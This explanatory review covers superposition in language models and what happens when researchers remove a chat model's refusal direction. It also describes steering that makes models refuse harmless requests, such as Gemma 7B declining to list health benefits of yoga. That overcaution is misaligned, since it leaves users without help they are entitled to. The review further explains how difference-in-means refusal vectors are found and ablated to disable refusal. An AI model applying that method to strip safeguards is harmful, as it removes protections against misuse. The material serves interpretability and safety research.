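# Superposition of benign and harmful features within single activation directions

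## What does it mean for a benign and a harmful feature to share a direction?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works by transforming long lists of numbers. Many of the concepts it uses correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. Researchers can find such a direction and strengthen or delete it, and the model's behaviour often changes to match. This makes directions attractive for safety work, because deleting the direction behind a dangerous behaviour might remove that behaviour. But a single direction may represent both something harmless and something harmful, in which case an edit meant to change one also changes the other.

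A "harmful" feature can be a model's representation of a request as harmful, a tendency to give harmful answers, or knowledge that a malicious user could exploit. Safeguards, most notably a chat model's tendency to refuse, also have directions, and these can overlap with harmless abilities in the same way. How much the overlap matters depends on its cause.

### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each token. This vector is called the residual stream. It starts as a fixed entry that the model looks up for the token. At every layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, then a small network called the MLP processes the result and adds its own output. After the last layer,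 the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add to the vector, what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless a later addition cancels it.

An activation is the state of the vector at a given layer and token. An activation of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is an arrow of length 1. The readout of an activation *x* along a direction *u*, written *u · x*, is how far *x* points along *u*. To compute it, one multiplies the matching entries of *u* and *x* and adds up the products. The same sum for two directions is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

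A feature is a property of the input, or of the output the model is about to produce, that the model represents internally: that the text is in French, say, or that it mentions a dog. The usual working assumption is that each feature has a direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of all features present, each multiplied by its strength:

*x* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + *f*₃*w*₃ + …

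Here *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and *w*ᵢ is its direction. The features can be very complicated functions of the text; only the last step, from strengths to the activation, has to be this simple. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Some concepts violate the assumption because they take up several dimensions or lie along a curve, but it holds often enough for edits along single directions to work.

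### More features than dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions can have at most *d* directions that are all at right angles to one another. In the Qwen 2.5 family of open models, *d* is 1,536 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Text surely has more properties worth tracking than either model has dimensions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses very small networks to show how a model can get round the limit. Each network compresses a list of made-up features into a shorter list of hidden numbers and is trained to reconstruct the original list from them. Each feature has an arrow in the hidden space. The network adds up the arrows of the features present, reads the sum back along each arrow, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero (ReLU). Training penalises errors more heavily for features the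 experimenters marked as important.

With five features and two hidden dimensions, the result depended on how often the features occurred. When they were almost always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was present only one time in twenty, and all were equally important, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. This is called superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them.

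Sharing a direction is worthwhile when features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why in the smallest possible case, with two features and a single hidden number. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1, so a positive number indicates the first feature and a negative number indicates the second. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and neither can be detected. If each feature occurs independently with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*², and since both readings are then wrong, the total expected error is 2*p*². A network that stored the first feature perfectly and ignored the second would have an expected error of *p*. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one half, and for features that each occur in one text out of a hundred, the error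 is fifty times lower.

This calculation does not depend on what the two features mean. If a rare poison and a rare embroidery stitch seldom appear in the same text, training could give their features overlapping directions even though the two are unrelated.

However, Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small malicious changes to the input, since such a change can push slightly on many overlapping directions at once. Some combinations of features are also impossible for any decoder to recover. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane work perfectly if only one feature is present at a time, but if all three are present in equal strength, they sum to zero, the same result as an empty input. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes two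 conditions in its definition of superposition. Each feature in the set must have a nonzero overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's strength to within a stated tolerance.

A real model has room for far more features than a plane does. Two random directions in *d* dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine on the order of 1/√*d*, which is about 0.026 and 0.014 for the two Qwen models. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives this standard result from the geometry of the sphere. The number of directions that fit into a space with only small overlaps grows exponentially with *d*. But once features greatly outnumber dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them cannot fall below roughly 1/√*d*, however they are arranged.

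Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for this pattern in four families of open models. They measured the overlaps between the vectors that the final step uses to score each possible next token, and found that the average squared overlap falls roughly as 1/*d*, as the geometry predicts. This is evidence of crowding, but only among token vectors at the end of the model. In editing experiments, researchers mostly change the middle layers, where no one has a list of the features to measure, and they still dispute how far superposition explains the overlaps there.

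### Polysemantic neurons are a different matter

Superposition is often confused with polysemanticity, which is much easier to observe. A neuron is one number in a layer's internal list, and it is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, as many neurons do. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. As an indication of how common such neurons are, the blog post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write a short explanation capturing more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2.

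Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. If two features lie along two separate neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so reversing the rotation recovers both features completely. Bricken and colleagues give an example without rotation. A single on-off neuron must help predict the next token when exactly one of four equally likely features is present, and each feature calls for a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error drops to about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even though there is no superposition.

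A vector that a researcher picks out can appear to represent both a benign and a harmful feature even when the two features' directions do not overlap. For example, a vector halfway between two perpendicular feature directions has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each.

### Sparse autoencoders

Telling such cases apart requires the features' own directions, and a trained model does not come with a list of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that estimates these directions. Its first half takes an activation, subtracts a constant vector, multiplies by a matrix, adds another constant vector and sets negative results to zero. The result is a long list of strengths, one for each entry, or latent, in a dictionary. Each latent has a direction of length 1. The second half rebuilds the activation by adding up these directions in proportion to their strengths, plus a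 constant vector. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so a few latents must account for each activation. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, and a larger dictionary may split what a smaller one represents as a single feature, so a latent is best thought of as a guess at a feature.

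### Steering, ablation and leakage

A direction for one particular behaviour is easier to find. Researchers run the model on prompts that have some property and on prompts that lack it, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a difference-in-means vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed a vector for every layer and for several token positions, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on held-out prompts. This vector, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction.

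There are two standard things to do with a direction *v* once one has it. Steering adds a fixed amount *a* of it to the activation:

*x*′ = *x* + *a v*

Directional ablation removes whatever amount of it the activation contains:

*x*′ = *x* − (*v · x*) *v*

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount. Ablation removes each activation's component along *v*, so it greatly changes activations that point strongly along *v* and leaves those at right angles to it unchanged. After ablation, the readout along *v* is zero. Arditi and colleagues steer at one layer and ablate at every layer, in both cases at every token.

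Let *v* be the direction of a harmful feature and *u* the direction of a harmless one, with cosine *c* between them. Steering along *v* with strength *a* changes the readout of the harmless feature from *u · x* to *u · x* + *a c*. With *c* = 0.3 and *a* = 5, the shift is 1.5. If the harmless feature normally has a readout of 1 when it is present, later layers now receive a stronger signal than normal, even in text where the feature is absent. Steering with *a* = −5 lowers the readout by 1.5.

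If an activation contains only the harmless feature, at strength 1, its readout along *v* is *c*. Ablating *v* therefore subtracts *c v*, which leaves 1 − *c*² along *u*. With *c* = 0.3, the strength along *u* falls from 1 to 0.91.

| Cosine between the two directions | Shift from steering with *a* = 5 | Loss from ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014 (typical at random, *d* = 5,120) | 0.07 | 0.0002 |
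| 0.026 (typical at random, *d* = 1,536) | 0.13 | 0.0007 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.49 |

Leakage from steering is proportional to the cosine and grows without limit as steering strength increases. The loss from ablation is proportional to the square of the cosine and cannot exceed what was originally there. Ablation is therefore much less disruptive than steering when the overlap is small. A cosine of 0.3 is 12 to 21 times the typical value for random directions in the two Qwen models, so an overlap that large needs an explanation other than chance.

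This arithmetic describes only the layer being edited, and the rest of the model then processes the edited activation. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for a direction that controls refusal and is exactly at right angles to the difference-in-means vector. Removing either direction left the other unchanged in the edited layer, as the formulas above imply, but weakened it in later layers, because the layers in between mix directions that start out separate. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected a set of 67 in three models. Similarity between the steering directions accounted for at most 23% of the variation in these effects.

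Ablation can also damage a model when no second feature is involved. It sets the readout along *v* to zero, which may not be a value the model ordinarily produces. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that nothing guarantees the edited activation a meaningful place in activation space, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under ablation. Damage to a harmless ability after an edit is therefore only a hint of overlap.

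### Four ways for one direction to do two jobs

If ablating the vector for a harmful behaviour also makes a harmless skill worse, and the overlap is real, at least four explanations are possible.

One possibility is crowding, where two distinct, unrelated features overlap because the model has more features than orthogonal directions. Crowding should mostly produce small overlaps, around 1/√*d*, but they add up. A hundred unrelated features active at strength 1 would together shift a readout by about 0.14 in the larger Qwen model. Some features probably overlap more than average. In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, less frequent features had larger overlaps, and features for unusual harmful content might well be among the infrequent ones.

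Crowded features can be separated in principle. If both directions are known, the researcher can edit along the part of *v* that is perpendicular to *u*. With *c* = 0.3, an edit of the same size still has 95% of its effect along *v* and none along *u*. But the researcher cannot protect every feature at once when the features' directions span the whole space, because no direction is perpendicular to all of them. Someone then has to decide which harmless features to protect.

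Features can also overlap because their meanings or contexts are related. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress and rebuild lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", ended up with similar directions. This overlap helps the network rebuild the list, because the presence of one word is evidence for the other. Words about explosives and words about quarrying might have similar directions for the same reason.

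Elhage and colleagues had found something slightly different. In their toy networks, features that occur together took perpendicular directions when there was room and moved close together only when there was not. With even less room, the two merged, and the network kept only their sum. The results seem to differ because real text has broad patterns of co-occurrence that a few dimensions can summarise, while the simpler artificial data did not. Room also mattered in Prieto and colleagues' experiments, where the clusters were distinct with 200 hidden dimensions and fainter with 800. But the clusters came back when training included weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, so widening a model would not necessarily remove overlaps of this sort.

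Related features can be separated as long as each still has its own direction, but separating them removes overlap that carried information the model used. If the two have merged into a single direction, the distinction between them no longer exists at that layer, so no edit there can affect only one of them.

The overlap may also be in the researcher's vector rather than in the model. If activations are sums of features, then a difference-in-means vector contains every feature whose average strength differs between the two sets of prompts, weighted by the size of the difference. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from four safety-testing datasets and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset. Such datasets can easily differ in topic, tone or length as well as in harm. The vector will include those differences too, even if the model keeps all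 of these features at right angles to each other.

There is some evidence that this happens. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction by optimisation, penalising changes to the model's answers to harmless prompts. They then compared the effects of ablating this direction and the difference-in-means vector on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, scored 61.1 unedited, 52.8 after ablating the difference-in-means vector and 56.7 after ablating the optimised one. Averaged over seven models, ablating the optimised direction did 40% less damage. A good part of the damage therefore came from the choice of vector and could be avoided while still disabling refusal. It is unclear whether the rest has the same source. A mixed estimate is the easiest of the four conditions to fix, since better-matched prompts or a better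 search may be enough, without changing the model.

The last possibility is that a single mechanism serves both uses. Knowing which compounds react violently helps a chemist store them safely, but it also helps a poisoner or a bomb-maker. One of Ong and colleagues' test prompts comes from a person who claims to have permission to test a client's security and asks how credential stuffing (trying out stolen passwords in bulk) works from start to finish. A correct answer draws on the same knowledge whether or not the claim is true. In such a case there is only one direction, so there is no cosine to measure, and a better estimate of the direction would not separate the harmful use from the benign one.

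When a benign and a harmful use rely on the same knowledge, geometry cannot separate them, and removing the knowledge for one use removes it for the other. The purpose of a request may well be a separate feature, and a safeguard could act on that feature and leave the knowledge in place. How much this limits removal in practice depends on how much dangerous knowledge also has benign uses. Knowing how to make a particular weapon probably consists of a lot of ordinary chemistry and a few specific steps with no harmless use. If the model stores those steps separately, developers could remove them and keep the chemistry.

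## What does a model lose when its refusal direction is removed?

Refusal is a good test case for overlap because its direction is easy to find and removing it has an obvious effect. If harmless abilities shared that direction, removing it should also make the model worse at them.

Arditi and colleagues found that each of 13 open chat models, from five families and ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, had a single difference-in-means vector that controlled refusal. Ablating the vector largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the vector added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, explaining that yoga could be dangerous and that the poses can strain the body.

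Models with their refusal direction removed are now common. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated", the usual label for such models, in their names. Some have millions of downloads, which suggests they still work tolerably well, but download counts are a poor measure of ability.

### Scores before and after

Arditi and colleagues gave every model a set of standard tests before and after the edit. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, ARC consists of school science questions, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. The fourth was TruthfulQA, the test of popular falsehoods. For the largest model of each family, the scores changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

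| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three tests, the changes go in both directions and are mostly too small to distinguish from noise. TruthfulQA fell every time.

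The results across all 13 models are somewhat less consistent. Qwen 7B lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K. Its GSM8K score had been 48.1, so this was a net loss of about an eighth of its correct answers. Yi 34B also lost more than chance would explain on MMLU and on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. But the average fall across the 13 models was only half a point on MMLU, compared with 3.2 points on TruthfulQA.

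In all five families, larger models lost less on TruthfulQA, so the results for the largest models alone understate the typical loss. Yi 6B lost 5.9 points and Yi 34B lost 3.5, while the four Qwen models, from smallest to largest, lost 4.6, 3.7, 2.5 and 1.4. Crowding would predict this pattern, because larger models have more dimensions and so more room for separate directions. But the pattern is weak evidence for crowding, because larger models also differ from smaller ones in many other ways.

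What a model loses also depends on which vector is removed. Arditi and colleagues started with many candidate vectors for each model and discarded any whose ablation noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Their results therefore show that each model has at least one refusal direction that overlaps little with the tested abilities. Some of the discarded candidates may have controlled refusal just as well and done more damage. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as more an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find such directions.

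### Why TruthfulQA scores fall

Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA comes close to the topics that models refuse to discuss, with categories that include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. One of its questions is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unedited Llama 3 8B replied that the government does not lie about this and that there is no conclusive evidence of alien ships. After ablation, it said there was no definitive proof but suggested reasons a government might hide the truth, such as to avoid a panic.

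The ablated model evidently retained the information that the evidence was lacking. It had become less likely to reject the question's premise, which is a mild form of refusal. Ablation did not eliminate this behavior, at least in a larger model. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the ablated Llama 3 70B answered that none exists and explained how we know the Earth is round.

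If this account is right, TruthfulQA scores should fall whenever a model stops refusing, whatever the method. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work by Yang and colleagues, who removed models' guardrails through further training, without picking out any direction, and also saw scores drop. However, removing the optimised refusal direction that Wollschläger and colleagues found caused a 40% smaller drop, so perhaps 60% of the original drop, at most, is an unavoidable result of losing refusal.

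*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested whether ablating the refusal direction damages moral judgement, which seems at least as close to refusal as conspiracy theories are. In three chat models, from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, probes (simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations) detected several kinds of moral content without error, both before and after ablation. In one of the models, moral judgement on 48 forced-choice scenarios also barely changed, with the two scores, 0.73 and 0.75, differing by about one scenario.

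Perfect probe scores are limited evidence, because a probe can still score perfectly when the signal it detects has become much weaker. The geometry is more convincing, because in the same model the refusal direction had an average absolute cosine of only 0.06 with the directions for the different kinds of moral content. At that overlap, ablation removes about 0.4% of a feature's strength.

An ability's topic being close to refusal is therefore probably not enough to make the ability vulnerable to removing the refusal direction. Models score better on TruthfulQA when they contradict misleading questions, but they can choose between moral options without contradicting anyone. This difference would explain why the TruthfulQA score fell and the moral-choice score did not, though no one seems to have tested it directly.

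### Multiple-choice tests and written answers

Of the four tests in the table, only GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution. The others are multiple choice, and evaluators usually score such tests by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, without having it write anything. A model could therefore score well on them and still ramble or repeat itself in conversation.

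Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. They tried to use steering to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by something in the prompt, in 16 models. Steering tends to disrupt a model more than ablation does, so removing refusal may well do less damage, but the benchmarks would be just as bad at detecting it.

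Arditi and colleagues had some evidence about written text. On GSM8K, 12 of the 13 models stayed within 1.6 points of their original scores after ablation. On a sample of mostly web text, ablation changed the models' prediction error (cross-entropy loss) very little, by between −0.017 and +0.027 from starting values of about 2 or more.

They then repeated the measurement on replies that each unedited model had written to harmless instructions. The loss rose in all 13 models, by 0.003 to 0.068, with the largest rise in Yi 34B, from 0.191 to 0.259. The unedited model had written each reply by always choosing the token it gave the highest probability, so almost any change to the model would make the same text less likely. The higher loss therefore shows that the edited model would write something different, which need not be worse.

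Subtracting the refusal vector instead of ablating it multiplied the loss on these replies by two to four. Activations on harmless prompts contain little of the refusal direction, so ablation changes them little, while subtraction pushes them well outside their normal range.

On a random sample of harmless prompts, the ablated Llama 3 8B also wrote nearly the same answers as the original, often word for word. For example, it named the same foods native to Mexico and described them identically. Its one-sentence summary of an eyewear company differed, giving the company's valuation where the original gave the number of customers.

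These answers are all short, however, and small disturbances can add up over a long one. Suppose an edit gives a model a 1 in 10,000 chance of going off track at each token, and the model never recovers once it has. A multiple-choice test that scores a single token would almost never detect this, but the edit would spoil about 5% of 500-token answers and 39% of 5,000-token answers.

### Reasoning models

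Reasoning models normally produce answers of several thousand tokens because they write out a long chain of thought before they reply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) studied four open reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Two DeepSeek models and one from the Qwen3 family had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had learned through reinforcement learning, which included practice at reasoning about safety policies.

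The researchers tested whether these models decide to refuse before or during reasoning. For each prompt they generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If a model had decided before reasoning, answers from a single chain should vary as much as answers from different chains, but they varied less. In the DeepSeek model based on Llama, the average standard deviation for a prompt was 0.212 across all answers and 0.108 among answers from the same chain. In GPT-OSS-20B, the corresponding figures were 0.045 and 0.003.

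So at least some of these models' refusals are determined during reasoning. Refusal might be harder to separate from their other abilities, since the same chain of thought produces both the solution to a problem and the choice to help or refuse.

Removing a refusal direction made all four models more compliant, but it worked less reliably than in chat models and did more harm to their other abilities. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and difficult reasoning puzzles (BBEH Mini). Scores fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, typically by 5 to 30% of the original score. By comparison, Yi 34B's loss of 1.4 points on MMLU was about 2% of its original score. Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general ability.

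Some models also failed to finish their reasoning more often after ablation. The effect was largest for GPT-OSS-20B on prompts it would normally refuse. Ablating a direction computed from the tokens at the end of the prompt raised the share of its chains of thought that didn't finish within the token limit from 2.4% to 39.9%, and some chains looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. Ablating a direction computed from the chain of thought raised the share only to 4.1%. Because two refusal directions from the same model gave such different results, it is hard to say how much of the damage comes from removing refusal itself.

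The comparison with chat models is also imperfect. Yamaguchi and colleagues contrasted prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered, all of them harmful or borderline, whereas Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with plainly harmless ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues also chose their directions by their effect on refusal and by whether the model still produced complete, coherent text, without checking that answers to harmless prompts stayed the same. Their vectors may therefore contain more unrelated features. AIME also has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points.

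The tests may account for some of the gap. No one tested the 13 chat models on long reasoning problems, and a few of them might have done badly. Qwen 7B's score fell by 13% on GSM8K, the only test in the earlier study that required written working, and that drop is in line with the reasoning models' results. By contrast, *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) found that four families of open models largely kept their general knowledge and their ability to use software tools after losing refusal. The damage may therefore depend more on how much uninterrupted reasoning a task requires than on the type of model.

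### When zero is the wrong value

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* attributes the nonsense that Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produced under ablation to a different cause, the value that ablation leaves behind. The model is a recurrent network, which reads text by updating a running memory instead of looking back at every earlier token as a transformer does.

Setting a readout to zero removes a concept only if zero means that the concept is absent. This is the case if the strength of the concept is proportional to the readout. But the strength may instead be an affine function of the readout, meaning that it also has a constant term:

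strength = *v · x* − *m*

Suppose the average readout is 10 on harmless prompts and 12 on harmful ones. Then *m*, the readout when the concept is absent, is 10, and the concept adds 2. Ablation sets the readout to zero, which moves the average harmless activation by 10, five times the difference between the two kinds of prompt, to a value that later layers may never have received in training. If *m* is close to zero, ablation hardly changes activations on harmless prompts, as seems to have been the case in the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied.

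The remedy is to set the readout to *m* instead of zero, which made the RWKV model write coherent text again. Inspecting its activations also showed that plain ablation had been a far stronger intervention in that model than in Llama 2.

Ablation and the corrected edit both make the readout along *v* the same for every token of every prompt, so the corrected edit restores none of the information that ablation removed. If the model had needed that information to write fluently, the nonsense would have continued. Its recovery is good evidence that the refusal direction was not also carrying something essential to fluent language. The evidence consists of sample outputs, though, so smaller losses that a benchmark would detect could remain.

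The same comparison might show what happened to the reasoning models, since Yamaguchi and colleagues used plain ablation. If GPT-OSS-20B stopped looping and the test scores recovered with the readout set to a normal value, refusal would be almost as separable in reasoning models as in chat models. If the scores stayed low, the models' reasoning would probably depend on something that varies along the refusal direction.

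## Is refusal one feature, and is it the same as recognising harm?

A chat model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb has presumably both recognised that the request is harmful and selected refusal as its response. If one feature does both, a model that loses the ability to refuse also loses the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If separate features do them, a model that no longer refuses may still recognise harm, and a monitoring program could read that signal. Developers could also stop a model from refusing harmless requests without making it less sensitive to real harm.

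The refusal direction may combine the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse, because Arditi and colleagues found it by contrasting harmful requests, which models mostly refuse, with harmless ones. Testing whether the two are separate requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues used prompts of this kind in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where it ends. When the researchers left these tokens out, models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that the decision to refuse often forms at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request and the last of the added tokens.

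At each position, they separately averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones, then checked which average was closer to prompts that fit neither group. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the refused harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to the answered harmless ones at the end of the added tokens. So activations at the first position reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the second reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

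The harmfulness direction is the difference between the averages at the first position. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction in Llama 2 is only about 0.1. At that similarity, ablating one direction removes about 1% of the other's strength in the edited layer.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so researchers cannot use refusal rates to distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues instead appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model normally replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

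The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, because a direction that merely caused refusal would have pushed the reply towards "No". The "No" result is not good evidence. "No" is itself a word of refusal, and adding the refusal direction also produced it when the request was about making a bomb, so the direction may simply make such words more likely, whatever the model's judgement of the request. A commenter on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, raised a similar objection, and the researchers agreed that the direction may produce refusal words without representing a true decision to decline.

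That result does not hold in every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen 2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% in an initial test but none in a more careful one, which used vectors of matched size and compared them with random directions.

The separation also varies with depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the harm and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a clearer separation in a multilingual model, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer between the harm direction and the change that accompanies refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to tell apart at layer 9, while that change was still growing at layer 18. The two studies define the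 refusal vector differently, which may explain some of their disagreement about the middle layers. In Llama 3.1, at least, an edit at layer 12 would probably change both features, and a later edit might change only one.

If refusal and recognising harm are separate, the harmfulness signal should remain when refusal fails, and there is good evidence that it does. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the models' internal harmfulness signal hardly changed. They also built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. It correctly classified 75% of harmful requests reworded to persuade Qwen 2 to comply, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

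Separation also has a drawback, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that harmful requests would activate both the harm and refusal directions and harmless requests would activate neither. Attacks then succeeded less than a quarter as often, with no increase in over-refusal and no loss of general ability. The two directions also became more alike in the fine-tuned layers. Overlap between a safeguard and the recognition of harm may therefore be desirable, unlike overlap between a safeguard and a harmless skill.

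### Does refusal draw on moral judgement?

Refusal might also depend on parts of moral judgement other than recognising harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tested this in OLMo 3 7B with 42 pairs of matched requests that call for opposite moral judgements. The experiment transferred part of the activation from one request in each pair to the other and measured how far the model's refusal and moral-judgement signals moved, on a scale where 1 is the effect of transferring the whole activation.

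| Moral directions transferred | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Transferring a single harm direction moved refusal by 0.33, more than all 16 moral directions did. So refusal in OLMo seems to depend on a fairly narrow harm signal, although 42 pairs are too few to be sure the gap between the two columns is real.

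In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, transferring moral content at layer 12 moved refusal by 0.85 and moral judgement by 0.79, while the harm direction alone moved refusal by only 0.59. Removing refusal also lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.604, while removing random directions left it at about 0.747. OLMo had lost almost no accuracy when refusal was removed. So the effect of removing refusal on moral judgement depends on the model, and the damage occurred in the one where refusal draws more broadly on moral content.

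### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 categories of requests. Six involve safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two involve things a model cannot do, such as transcribing audio or having a personal history, and two involve requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last comes from XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them.

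Each category has a difference-in-means vector, computed from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of these vectors had cosine similarities of around 0.4 to 0.6, but hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, and general safety and incomplete requests had one of 0.13. Vectors computed from different prompts in the same category had average cosines above 0.97, so sampling noise does not explain these differences. The category vectors formed two broad clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that are unclear or impossible.

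Some of the variation must come from topic, since prompts about hate speech have more in common than that a model should refuse them. Steering is a better test of whether the vectors do different things, and by the simplest measure, the refusal rate, they don't. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma at the highest strength, the model refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones, whichever vector they used.

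When a model refuses nearly everything, differences between the vectors can hardly show. At a moderate strength of 30, the vectors did differ, with refusals of harmless prompts ranging from 38% to 82%. But much of this was a difference in potency, meaning that the vectors had similar effects at different strengths. At strength 30, the hate speech vector made the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 65% of harmless ones. The vector for questions that treat the model as human had to be applied at strength 60 to produce similar rates, 100% and 66%.

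The reason the model gives for refusing varies with the steering vector. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the vector for incomplete requests replied that it could not understand the question. Steering along the vector for questions that treat the model as human produced the reply that an AI is not capable of stealing. In Gemma, all refusals from this second vector cited the model's limitations, but in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B the most common reason was still safety. A model can evidently refuse a harmful request without treating harm as the reason, which further supports the view that refusing and recognising harm are distinct.

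### Why steering works better than ablation

The results of ablation varied much more. The table shows the percentage of normally refused prompts that each model answered after Joad and colleagues removed a vector.

| Vector removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
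| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Even mix of all 11 (average of five) | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
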